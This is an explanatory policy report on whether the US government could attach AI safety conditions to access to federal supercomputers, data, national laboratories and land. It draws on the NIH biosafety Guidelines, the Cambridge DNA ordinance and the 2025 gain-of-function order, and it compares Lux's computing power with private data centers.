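# Safety conditions on public computing and national laboratory access for AI developers

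## What does it mean to attach a safety condition to public resources?

A safety condition on a public resource is an obligation to limit the harm an artificial intelligence (AI) system could do, which a developer accepts in exchange for something the government owns or pays for. Examples include time on a federal supercomputer, a scientific dataset, help from a national laboratory or a site for a data center. The condition applies only to developers that accept such a resource. American policy has a precedent in biology, where institutions that take National Institutes of Health (NIH) money for genetic engineering research agree to follow its biosafety rules, the NIH Guidelines. It is much less clear that the same method could work for AI, because the companies that build the most capable systems fund their work privately and already have very large amounts of computing.

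### The parts of a condition

A condition of access has five parts: a benefit, a recipient, an obligation, a check and a penalty. An ordinary federal grant has all five. The benefit is money, and the recipient is typically a state or local government or a non-profit organization. The recipient accepts the obligations in a grant agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Conditioning Federal Grant Awards* (2025), the White House budget office sets general terms for all federal grants, the agency in charge of a program adds its own, and Congress can write further ones into statute.

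Agencies check compliance mostly through reports and monitoring. An agency may ask every recipient in a program for performance data, such as the number of jobs a project created. If it considers a recipient high-risk, it can monitor that recipient more closely, reimburse its spending instead of paying in advance, or hold back the next phase of a project until it sees evidence of acceptable work. If a recipient breaks the terms, the agency may penalize it by ending the award. Money for later years also depends on compliance.

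The benefit can be computing time instead of money. For example, a company might receive a million hours on a supercomputer in exchange for promising to test a model. User agreements and leases are different legal instruments from grants, though, and follow different rules. An agreement may also leave out a check on compliance or a penalty. Without the check, the government learns of a breach only if somebody reports it, and without the penalty, it can do little about a breach it knows of.

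### How a condition differs from a law

A law applies even to people who take nothing from the state. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 calculations, whether or not they receive state money. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online collection of AI laws, reproduces the text. These developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. If they don't, they face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek in court.

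New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting for the most advanced AI, according to John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026). Congress has been slower. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, had not become law by the end of November 2026, and its wording was still in dispute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Conditions are appealing partly because a federal agency can write a term into an agreement without waiting for Congress to regulate the whole industry, provided that Congress has authorized the agency to impose that kind of term.

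However, a condition binds only those who agree to it. The Supreme Court compares federal spending laws to contracts, which a recipient must accept knowingly and voluntarily. In *Landor v. Louisiana Department of Corrections and Public Safety* (2026), which the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Conditions* (2026) discusses, a prisoner sought damages from two prison officials personally, under a statute that protects religious exercise in federally funded prisons. The Court rejected his claim because the officials' employer had accepted the federal money and its terms, but the officials themselves had not agreed to those terms.

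The usual penalty for breaking a condition also differs, because it concerns the funding itself. The agency may first give the recipient notice and a chance to correct the problem. After that, it may stop the money, recover what it has already paid or bar the recipient from future awards. Losing the money seriously hurts an institution that depends on federal funds, but a company that can buy the same thing elsewhere may face little more than the trouble of switching suppliers.

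California's Senate Bill 53 imposes safety duties on AI developers. It also provides for a consortium that, if the legislature funds the work, would design a public computing cluster named CalCompute and recommend how to choose its users. It does not make access to CalCompute depend on meeting the safety duties, as a condition of access would. The statute does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer, so the terms a company agrees with a federal agency could in principle displace some of its duties under California law.

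### Safety conditions and security conditions

Governments already attach many terms to the use of their computers and data, but most have little to do with whether an AI model is dangerous. A safety condition protects the public from the model. For example, an agency might let a company use a federal computing cluster on the understanding that the company will test its next model for dangerous abilities before release, such as whether it can give expert help in making a biological weapon. Requiring each of the company's engineers to pass a background check before opening a federal dataset is a security condition, because it protects the government's property from the user.

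The order that launched the Genesis Mission, a program led by the Department of Energy (DOE) to apply AI to science, sets conditions that protect federal assets. In the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the President directs the Secretary of Energy to set "uniform and stringent" rules on data access and cybersecurity for outside collaborators and to establish procedures for vetting everyone who seeks to use the program's resources. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, summarizes the order's requirements as classification rules, supply-chain security, federal cybersecurity standards, and controls on data with strong vetting of outside users. The order does not require a company to test its own commercial models or report accidents with them.

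Some conditions serve both security and safety. Vetting users can keep a would-be bioterrorist away from data on dangerous pathogens, which limits the harm that a model trained on those data could do. A rule that a developer must protect its model's weights (the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy) sounds like security, but the weights belong to the company and the main danger from their theft is to everyone else. It is therefore better to sort conditions by purpose than by technical content, because a long list of passwords, background checks and encryption standards can otherwise be mistaken for an AI safety policy.

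### Compute and its units

Governments share compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, with AI researchers more often than any other resource. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) defines compute as specialized chips together with the data centers and electricity that run them. Training adjusts a model on huge quantities of data until it performs well, and it takes far more calculation than any other stage of development. Running the finished model for users and doing research, including safety research, also require compute, so a company must divide a limited supply among all three. The compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, according to the same paper.

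People measure compute in four main ways:

- **Chips.** The simplest measure is to count the processors. Most of those used for AI descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images on screens. A count of chips says little unless one also knows the model of chip, because newer ones are much faster.
- **Node-hours.** A supercomputer consists of many linked computers called nodes, and its operators hand out time on them much as a car club hands out hours with a car. Argonne LCRC, a computing center at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, gives the formula: the number of nodes multiplied by the hours of use. A project that runs on 100 nodes for a full day uses 2,400 node-hours.
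- **Megawatts.** A megawatt is a million watts, a rate of electricity use. Builders describe data centers in megawatts because the power supply limits how many chips a site can run.
- **Total calculations.** This is the number of arithmetic steps that went into training a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have fractional parts.

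Recipients of public computing get it in the form of node-hours. The DOE Office of Science's *ALCC Allocation Request Cap* lists 20 million node-hours available through one of the department's allocation programs on the Frontier supercomputer. No project may request more than 2 million, which would keep 1,000 nodes busy for 83 days. The amount of computing in a node-hour varies by machine. At Argonne LCRC, a node has 128 processor cores on one cluster and 36 on another, while on a third cluster one node-hour equals eight GPU-hours.

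Total calculations are the best measure for comparing models, and California's statute uses them. Their abbreviation, FLOP, is easily confused with FLOPS, which engineers use for calculations per second. The first is a quantity, like the distance a car has driven, and the second is a rate, like its speed. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) gives the example of a machine that performs one petaFLOP, or a quadrillion (10^15) operations, every second, which adds up to 86,400 petaFLOP in a day. At that pace, reaching California's threshold of 10^26 operations would take about 3,200 years, which is why developers use many thousands of chips at once.

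Safety conditions are easier to attach to compute than to most other ingredients of AI. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that governments can detect compute, measure it and deny people access to it, because it consists of physical machines that only a few companies know how to make. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and share. A laboratory that runs a supercomputer can close a user's account in the middle of a project, but it cannot take back a dataset the user has already downloaded. Their argument concerns compute in general, though, and most compute is privately owned. A federal agency can refuse access only to machines that it owns or rents.

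### Companies and laboratories

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The word "frontier" has no fixed technical meaning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it loosely for AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced current systems, so the set of frontier models changes whenever a better one appears. California's legal definition sets a threshold of 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original training run and later retraining. A legal threshold is easier to apply but becomes outdated as computing power grows, so the statute requires a state department to review the definition every year.

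A hyperscaler is a company that builds and runs data centers worldwide on the largest scale, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet or Meta. Broadband Breakfast's *Hyperscale Data Centers to Reach 67% of Global Capacity by 2031* (2026) reports that the market research firm Synergy Research Group estimates hyperscalers' share of the world's data center capacity at 48 percent and expects it to reach 67 percent by 2031. The figures cover data centers of every kind, so they don't give hyperscalers' exact share of AI chips. Alphabet is both a hyperscaler and, through Google, a frontier developer. A company that dislikes the terms on a public machine can often rent from a hyperscaler instead.

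The main institutions on the government's side are the national laboratories. The Department of Energy (DOE) has 17 of them. According to its *Office of Laboratory Policy*, they do research that does not suit universities or companies because of its scope, its equipment or the mix of disciplines it needs. The federal government owns all 17 but runs only the National Energy Technology Laboratory itself, as Anderson explains in *Director's Corner*, a column for that laboratory. Contractors, which may be universities, other non-profit organizations or industrial firms, manage the other 16 under long-term contracts, and DOE can replace a contractor without breaking up the laboratory. The scientists a company meets at a national laboratory therefore usually work for a contractor, although the building, the instruments and the mission are federal.

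### What the government can offer, and to whom

The government could attach safety conditions to four public resources. The first is computing time. Academic researchers and students can apply for it through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a program led by the National Science Foundation, and other users can request it on the Department of Energy's (DOE) supercomputers. The second is data. Federal agencies hold large scientific collections built through decades of public investment, and the Genesis Mission is meant to train AI models on them. The third is the laboratories' expertise and facilities, including staff who test how useful AI models would be in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. DOE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists this work among the department's contributions to AI security. The fourth is federal land, where DOE plans to have private companies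 build AI data centers and the power plants to supply them.

The NIH precedent fits these resources badly in one respect. NIH paid for much of the research that its biosafety rules governed, so universities that wanted to do that research had a strong reason to accept the rules, but frontier AI is privately funded. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes over 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2025 to industry. That figure counts models rather than dollars and includes some models far from the frontier, but it suggests that a government has little room to steer AI development mainly by paying for it. The report also finds that the companies behind several of the largest models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, no longer disclose their training code or dataset sizes, which makes it harder for outsiders to check whether they meet any obligations they accept.

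University researchers seldom have large computers of their own, so they would probably accept many conditions to get public computing time, but they do not train the most powerful models. The central question is whether computing time, data, laboratory help or land is valuable enough to persuade any of the companies that train those models to accept the conditions.

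## How did NIH grants make biosafety rules binding?

The NIH Guidelines grew out of a voluntary pause in research. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Some worried that an altered bacterium might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already carry. The letter, which had no legal force, also asked the director of NIH to consider drawing up guidelines.

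Scientists met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference center in California to discuss how the work could resume. The meeting led to a system for estimating a project's risk and choosing precautions to match, according to MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025), an article about MIT scholar Robin Scheffler's research. The federal government then adopted similar principles for research it funded, and NIH issued its first Guidelines in June 1976.

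The Guidelines never became a regulation. Members of Congress later introduced several bills to regulate recombinant DNA research directly, but none passed. *Innovation in biosafety oversight*, an article about an agreement between biosafety committees, attributes the bills' failure partly to the success of the Guidelines. Without a statute, the terms of the grants that institutions accepted made the federal rules binding.

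### The funding clause

Under the current edition, which NIH issued in April 2024, an institution that receives NIH money for research on recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids (DNA, RNA and chemically made versions of them) must ensure that all its research of that kind follows the Guidelines, "irrespective of the source of funding." For example, if a university has an NIH grant for splicing genes into yeast and a drug company pays for similar work in another building, the company-funded work must follow the Guidelines too. If it does not, NIH can suspend the yeast grant.

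Nova Southeastern University's training presentation *NIH Guidelines Overview* explains that the scope is this wide because biosafety means little unless every investigator on the premises observes it. It also warns staff that "guidelines" does not mean "optional" and notes that the rules apply more broadly than many other NIH grant requirements.

The Guidelines can also apply to a product after it leaves the institution. If a university uses NIH money to develop a gene therapy and then sponsors or takes part in a human trial of it, the trial must comply even if someone else pays for it. Handing over the material without collaborating further does not count as taking part. NIH money for unrelated research does not trigger the rules. A hospital whose only NIH grant pays for a survey of eating habits can splice genes with private money without following the Guidelines, unless it also has a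 grant from another federal agency that has adopted them.

The scientist in charge of a project at a covered institution makes the first assessment of risk. The Guidelines sort organisms into four risk groups, from those that do not cause disease in healthy adults to those likely to cause serious or fatal disease for which treatment is not usually available. The scientist starts from the organism's risk group, considers what the experiment will do to it, and proposes one of four biosafety levels, which set the laboratory practices and equipment. The institutional biosafety committee then makes its own assessment and must approve many experiments before they can start. A few kinds of experiment also need NIH approval, such as cloning the gene for a toxin that kills at 100 nanograms or less per kilogram of body weight.

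The committee must have "no fewer than five members," at least two of whom are unaffiliated with the institution and represent the surrounding community. Members may not review a project they work on or have a direct financial interest in. The committee reviews projects periodically after approving them, and the institution must give the public the committee's minutes on request.

The institution must report significant problems and violations, as well as "any significant research-related accidents and illnesses," to NIH within thirty days. It must report certain exposures immediately. Breaking the rules can lead to "suspension, limitation, or termination" of NIH money for the project and for other recombinant research at the institution. As a milder penalty, NIH can require its own approval before any recombinant project there goes ahead.

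### What made the rules bind

A document called "guidelines" could bind a university because the university needs the money (dependence), the obligation covers most of the relevant work (reach), someone checks what the laboratories do (checking), and NIH can withdraw the money (penalty).

NIH describes itself as the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, and few research universities could replace its grants from other sources. The clause also puts the pressure on the university. A biologist with a generous private grant may not care about NIH's rules, but the university that employs the biologist and owns the laboratory does, so its administrators have a reason to police work that NIH doesn't fund.

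The Guidelines apply to an institution's research regardless of who funds it, but they define the hazard by technique. A laboratory that studies a naturally occurring pathogen without altering its genes is outside them, even if the pathogen is far more dangerous than the gene-spliced yeast that the Guidelines do cover. Other federal rules cover some of these pathogens. NIH is now proposing to bring naturally occurring human pathogens under its own biosafety policy, in effect admitting that the original boundary left out serious risks.

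Institutions mostly check their own compliance. NIH certifies laboratories at the highest biosafety level and inspects them periodically, but it inspects others only "as deemed necessary." The institution's own safety officer carries out routine inspections, and the institution must appoint one only for certain work, such as research at the two highest biosafety levels or in volumes above ten liters. This saves NIH from employing a large inspectorate and leaves review to people who know the building, but it also means that a university employee often decides whether the university has broken its promise.

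After 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a University of Pennsylvania gene therapy trial in 1999, NIH asked researchers for information about other trials that used the same kind of virus to deliver genes. They disclosed 691 serious adverse events, only 39 of which they had reported to NIH promptly, as the Guidelines required. Many of the patients were already gravely ill, so the treatment did not necessarily cause these events, but the funding condition had not given NIH the reports it needed to find out.

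*Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* surveyed American institutions in 2024 about their oversight of research with a high potential for misuse and of experiments that make pathogens more able to cause a pandemic. Respondents at institutions with larger biosafety teams described more effective reporting. Public and non-profit institutions were more likely than for-profit ones to review experiments beyond what federal policy required. The survey is only indirect evidence about the Guidelines, because it concerned a separate federal policy and respondents were describing their own employers. The results do fit the idea that institutions with weaker ties to public funding do less than they could.

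As gene therapy trials spread from large academic hospitals to smaller clinics, many clinics hired commercial services to administer biosafety review instead of running their own committees. The share of NIH-registered committees with outside administration rose from 35 percent in 2019 to 60 percent in 2021, according to *A Changing World in Gene Therapy Research*. A specialist company may know more about gene therapy than a small clinic could, but it knows less about the building and the staff, and the clinics whose work it reviews pay its fees.

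It is unclear how often NIH has cut off funds. NIH's (2026) comparison of its current and proposed rules does not give the number of suspended or terminated awards. In one well-known case, NIH found in 1981 that Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, had broken its rules by treating two patients abroad with recombinant DNA, and he lost part of his federal funding. A rarely used penalty can still be effective if institutions fear it, but few sanctions could equally mean that NIH seldom learns of violations. The missing adverse-event reports make the second explanation hard to dismiss.

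### Companies without NIH money

A company that takes no NIH money for this kind of research doesn't have to follow the Guidelines. A separate part of them encourages such companies to comply voluntarily and makes concessions to them. Members of a company's committee may review a project in which they have a direct financial interest, unless they work on it or are outside members. To protect its trade secrets, a company can lend NIH its records so that officials can decide whether they would have to release them under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that gives the public access to federal records. If the company doesn't like the answer, it can take the records back, and NIH keeps no copies.

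These concessions removed some of companies' reasons not to volunteer, but NIH still had no award to suspend if a volunteer broke the rules or stopped volunteering. In terms of the four features, volunteers accepted some checking, but they did not depend on NIH, faced no penalty, and chose how much of their work to submit. Cities that wanted more certainty about private laboratories had to pass laws.

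### The Cambridge ordinance

In 1976 Harvard University planned to renovate a laboratory for viral and genetic research at a raised biosafety level. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held public hearings on whether the work would endanger residents. Cambridge Day (2026) reports that the hearings led to a six-month moratorium while a board of seven residents studied the question. The members included a nun who worked as a nurse and a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company, and none had experience in biological research. They heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. They unanimously concluded that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's.

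The Cambridge city council voted nine to none on February 7, 1977, to adopt the *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977). The ordinance applied to "all recombinant DNA experiments in the City of Cambridge," whoever paid for them. It required laboratories to conform strictly to the NIH Guidelines, including any later amendments, so the city did not have to write its own technical code. The council added some duties, such as testing altered organisms for resistance to common antibiotics and trying to detect whether they had survived in laboratory workers' intestines. It also banned the most hazardous class of experiments.

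A new city committee reviewed every research proposal and could visit laboratories. The fine for a violation was $200 a day, small even then, but the city's health commissioner could also close the facility. This gave the city power over private companies that NIH did not have.

In 1980 the ordinance met its first major commercial test when the biotechnology company Biogen announced plans for a plant in East Cambridge. The Harvard Crimson (1980) reported that officials had little power to block the plant because the ordinance required only that the company follow the NIH Guidelines under the local board's supervision. City councilor Alfred Vellucci argued for new rules, partly because manufacturing involves different processes from research. His other reason, according to the Crimson's *Hospitality Cambridge Style* (1980), was that private corporations would do the work instead of universities.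 The council recalled its review board to write guidelines for manufacturing.

The council extended the ordinance the following year, mainly with private manufacturers in mind. Large facilities had to undergo an annual inspection, provide health checks for employees and warn the city before doing riskier research. The companies doing the work also had to pay for a professional enforcement staff, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*. The city was in charge of enforcement, whereas under the NIH arrangement the institution does most of the checking.

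Biogen stayed and opened its facility in 1983. When the city accidentally left the rules out of its published bylaws, which made them inactive, Biogen officials reminded it to put them back. Scheffler explains this mainly by the need to finance buildings. Venture capitalists would pay for promising research, but a banker lending money to construct a plant wanted to know whether the company would still have its permits ten years later. The federal Guidelines did not settle this because they dealt with research, while the local rules also covered products. Other Massachusetts towns passed similar rules, and eventually the state's biotechnology trade association and property developers were among those asking for them.

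Companies had other reasons to accept Cambridge's terms. Many had founders on the faculties of nearby universities, and the area had many trained biologists, so a company that left to escape an inspection would have lost far more than it gained. Some companies did look for lighter rules, mostly in California. In neighboring Somerville, Genetics Institute withdrew its proposal for a facility after an alderman refused to support it, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Firm Withdraws Bid Amid Regulation*. The alderman said he understood that the company was looking elsewhere. He would have preferred to ban all DNA research, so the case is better evidence about outright opposition than about the burden of safety rules.

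Companies therefore depended on Cambridge too, though for its location rather than a grant. *Local recombinant DNA ordinance* (Lipson and Chalfen, 2000) reports over 40 companies doing recombinant DNA work in the city. Today, 130 hold permits for biological research. The rules did not drive the industry away, but these counts don't show how many companies would have come without the rules, or how many would have accepted the same rules in a city without Harvard and MIT.

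The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022) still requires a permit, and applicants must agree in writing to follow the guidelines, allow reasonable inspections and submit a safety manual. These terms are much like those of a grant, but nobody can work with recombinant DNA in the city without agreeing to them. Eight other cities and two states also passed laws on DNA research, so a company's duties still depend on where it builds.

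### NIH's proposed replacement

NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), issued in August, sets out a draft biosafety policy that would replace the Guidelines. The main changes are as follows.

| | Current Guidelines | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| NIH money that triggers the rules | Money for recombinant or synthetic nucleic acid research | Any NIH funding |
| Work covered | Recombinant and synthetic nucleic acids, including in plants | Laboratory research with natural human pathogens, toxins, prions, and genetically modified cells and organisms other than plants |
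| Institution's commitment | Registers its committee and files annual updates | An authorized official signs an assurance, which NIH must approve and which lasts four years |
| Reports to NIH | Significant problems, violations, accidents and illnesses | Suspected laboratory infections, releases that could endanger the community, all incidents at the two highest biosafety levels, more serious ones at level 2, and all violations |
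| Public access to incident reports | On request under the Freedom of Information Act | The institution posts every report on its website, including those it need not send to NIH |

The draft would extend the policy's reach considerably. A hospital with a single NIH grant for a survey of eating habits would have to apply the policy to all its laboratory research with biohazards. Public posting would let neighbors and journalists check on an institution without filing a request. But the draft would also reduce some of the work, since one committee member could approve certain low-risk projects on the committee's behalf and institutions would no longer report minor accidents to NIH.

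NIH accepted comments until October 19, 2026. The policy would take effect six months after final publication, so it could not replace the Guidelines before the second half of April 2027. NIH asked, among other things, how effective its enforcement mechanisms are and how to encourage voluntary compliance at institutions it does not fund, which would still be free not to comply.

### The 2025 order on biological research

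In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety and security of biological research. It covers a narrower and more dangerous group of experiments, known as gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, the order directed agencies to treat a grantee's violation as a violation by the grantee's institution. Violators may lose their funding immediately and be barred from federal life-science grants for up to five years. The order also called for stricter rules on where federally funded laboratories buy synthetic DNA.

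The government has carried out part of the order. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists an implementation notice that NIH published on May 7, 2025, and another from June 18 about ending or suspending dangerous gain-of-function research. The permanent rules came more than a year later, on July 20, 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that meets its definition of dangerous gain-of-function. Work that might meet the definition can receive federal money only after an independent federal review body recommends it.

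Under the Guidelines, an institution risks losing its NIH money for recombinant research. The new policy strengthens the penalty, so that an institution risks losing life-science money from federal agencies generally, for up to five years. Grantees must also confirm that their compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them. *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (Mondaq, 2026) warns that this exposes them to the False Claims Act, under which the government can sue people who obtain its money by false statements.

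The policy also adds checks outside the institution, though each still begins with a scientist's own judgment of the work. Scientists must state in writing whether their proposal falls under the definitions, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. If funded research unexpectedly crosses into the banned category, the scientist must stop the work at once and notify the agency within 24 hours.

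Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that some infectious disease and biosafety experts object that the policy could stop carefully supervised work that helps countries prepare for outbreaks. The policy gave agencies until October 18, 2026, to set up the review body and until November 17 to issue guidance to institutions, which have until January 16, 2027, to form their own review panels. The earlier suspension of potentially dangerous federally funded research stays in place until agencies have issued their guidance and set up the reviews.

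The order's plan for research without federal money has made less progress. The order gave the White House science office 180 days to develop and implement a strategy for governing such research, and that deadline passed in November 2025. The July 2026 policy requires institutions that receive federal life-science money to report their privately funded gain-of-function work to the government every year. Institutions that receive none are only "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight, though the policy warns that failing to do so may affect their future eligibility for federal funding and contracts. That warning matters mainly to companies that hope to sell to the government.

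The ban does not cover purely computational research, including the development of models and software, unless the research involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor developments that involve both biology and AI. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping dangerous gain-of-function research at every American organization would need further legislation, and another group of agencies is to explore the options.

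## How much computing does the government have next to private companies?

NIH has influence over universities because they need its money, but the largest AI developers have far more computing than the government could offer them. Lux, DOE's newest AI supercomputer, has less than 1 percent of the capacity of the largest private AI data center.

### The government's machines

Lux, a computer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, opened to scientific users on November 16, 2026. OLCF, the Oak Ridge computing facility that runs it, lists more than 4,000 AMD AI chips in the machine. Lux supplies 3.5 million node-hours a year. Half go to the Genesis Mission, and AMD and paying customers use the rest.

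DOE also owns three larger and older supercomputers: El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne. TOP500 (2025), a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, lists measured speeds of 1.81 exaflops for El Capitan, 1.35 for Frontier and 1.01 for Aurora. An exaflop here is 10^18 calculations per second. In the November 2026 ranking, the three ranked second, third and fourth behind a Chinese system, and Lux ranked 14th.

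This ranking is a poor guide to AI capacity because it measures speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which stores each number to about 16 significant digits. Simulations of the climate or a nuclear explosion need that precision. AI training uses much less precise numbers, which chips can process faster. Lux has a peak speed of 0.317 exaflops in 64-bit arithmetic and 20 exaflops in 8-bit arithmetic, about 63 times as fast.

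DOE plans several more machines. Discovery, Lux's successor at Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL), is due in 2028, according to the laboratory. NNSA (2026), the DOE agency responsible for nuclear weapons, expects two systems, Mission and Vision, to be fully running at Los Alamos National Laboratory in 2027 and 2028, but its announcement does not give their size. The biggest change could come from Solstice at Argonne. DOE announced in October 2025 that it planned to use 100,000 NVIDIA Blackwell chips in that system.

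### The private data centers

Companies use many different chips, so Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, converts them into a common unit called the "H100-equivalent." One unit is the peak 8-bit speed of an NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip, which Epoch AI puts at 1,979 trillion calculations per second. Lux's 20 exaflops therefore come to about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

The largest private site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI and has about 1,475,000, nearly 150 times as many as Lux. OpenAI uses the second largest, in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle owns. The third largest, in New Carlisle, Indiana, belongs to Amazon and serves Anthropic. Even the fifth largest, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, has about 76 times Lux's capacity.

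The gap is smaller in electrical power. El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora together drew about 93 megawatts in the TOP500 tests, while the computers at Colossus 2 can draw 1,246 megawatts, 13 times as much. Power is a weaker measure of AI capacity, because newer chips do more calculations per watt and the three public machines must also run simulations.

Epoch AI bases its figures on satellite images, building permits and company statements. Its estimates of a site's power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, and the order of the largest sites is uncertain. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on November 6, still ranked New Carlisle ahead of Colossus 2. Errors of this size could change which company comes first, but they are far too small to account for the gap between the companies' sites and Lux.

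Private sites are also growing faster than the government adds computing capacity. The capacity of the largest private site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. Oak Ridge originally planned to deploy Lux in early 2026, but it opened that November. The largest private site had about 490,000 H100-equivalents in late February and three times as many when Lux opened.

Solstice would narrow the gap considerably if DOE builds it as announced. If each of its chips is about as fast as one of Lux's, the machine would have roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents, about a sixth of what Colossus 2 has now. But Epoch AI projects that a data center in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, will reach 3.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2027 and that Meta's Hyperion will reach 3.7 million by the start of 2028.

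### The money

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) calculates from October earnings reports that the four largest hyperscalers plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 on capital investment, meaning long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. The total is slightly below the July forecast, mainly because Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion after outside suppliers delivered data center capacity late. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all expect to spend more in 2027.

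A Senate committee's draft bill would provide about $467.8 million for Genesis Mission work in fiscal 2027, the budget year that began in October 2026. According to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, both chambers rejected the White House's request for a $1.2 billion DOE office for AI and quantum computing. Congress had not passed a final figure by late November, and the laboratories were running on a temporary measure that continued the previous year's funding until December 11.

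The four companies plan to spend between 1,540 and 1,580 times as much in a year as the Senate proposed for the Genesis Mission, or more than that amount every six hours.

| | Federal government | Private companies | Sources and dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing at one site, in H100-equivalents | Lux: about 10,000 | Colossus 2: 1,475,000; Stargate Abilene: 1,019,000; New Carlisle: 818,000; Meta Prometheus: 770,000; Fairwater Atlanta: 769,000 | OLCF and Epoch AI, November 2026 |
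| Power, in megawatts | Aurora: 39; El Capitan: 30; Frontier: 25 | Colossus 2: 1,246; New Carlisle: 1,037; Stargate Abilene: 824; Meta Prometheus: 676; Fairwater Atlanta: 636 | TOP500, November 2025; Epoch AI, November 2026 |
| Spending in a year | Genesis Mission: $0.468 billion (Senate draft for fiscal 2027) | Amazon: $220 billion; Alphabet: $195–205 billion; Microsoft: $170 billion; Meta: $135–145 billion (plans for 2026) | FedScoop, November 2026; Fitzgerald, October 2026 |

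The ratio exaggerates the difference in some ways. The Genesis Mission is only one federal program, and about 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion to it, although FedScoop does not say over how many years. If they spent it all in one year, the ratio would be about 1 to 150. The private total also includes spending on things other than AI. For example, Amazon Web Services, its cloud business, accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion that Amazon invested in the third quarter.

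Epoch AI concludes that even most AI compute probably goes to uses other than building frontier models, such as running existing products, though the leading developers' share could grow considerably within a few years. However, the total leaves out Oracle and SpaceXAI, which own two of the five largest sites.

Congress could also increase the public figure by spending much more. The administration's defense request for fiscal 2027 includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That is nearly 100 times the Senate's Genesis figure and about a sixteenth of the private plans. The administration wanted Congress to approve the money through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass some spending by a simple majority. The senior Democrat on the Senate's defense spending panel has said Congress is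 out of time for that, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House*.

### Training a frontier model on Lux

Could a developer train a frontier model on Lux? Epoch AI lists Grok 4, released in 2025 by xAI (now SpaceXAI), as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 calculations. Newer models may have used more, but their developers rarely publish the number.

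Lux can do at most 20 × 10^18 calculations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. No training run reaches the peak, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Assuming that the run achieves 30 percent of it, the speed falls to 6 × 10^18 calculations per second. The time needed is then

5 × 10^26 ÷ (6 × 10^18) ≈ 83 million seconds,

or about 965 days. If the developer had only the half of the machine that the Genesis Mission does not use, training would take about 5.3 years. By then the model would be long out of date.

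On the same assumptions, Colossus 2 would need less than a week. The estimate also assumes that the company uses the entire site for one model, though companies usually divide a site among several jobs. If the company used only a tenth of the site, the run would still take just over two months.

The result for Lux depends on how efficiently the machine runs and on whether 8-bit numbers are precise enough throughout. The run would take about 723 days at 40 percent efficiency and about 1,447 days at 20 percent. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* calculated that Lux reached about 70 percent of its 64-bit peak in the TOP500 test, but that test solves a single large set of equations, which suits such machines well. Developers often use 16-bit numbers for at least some of the work, which would roughly halve the speed and push the total toward five years.

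The computing used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, the largest run a year after Grok 4 would take about 2.5 × 10^27 calculations, or 13 years on all of Lux. Even a run that just reached California's legal threshold of 10^26 calculations would occupy the whole machine for more than six months.

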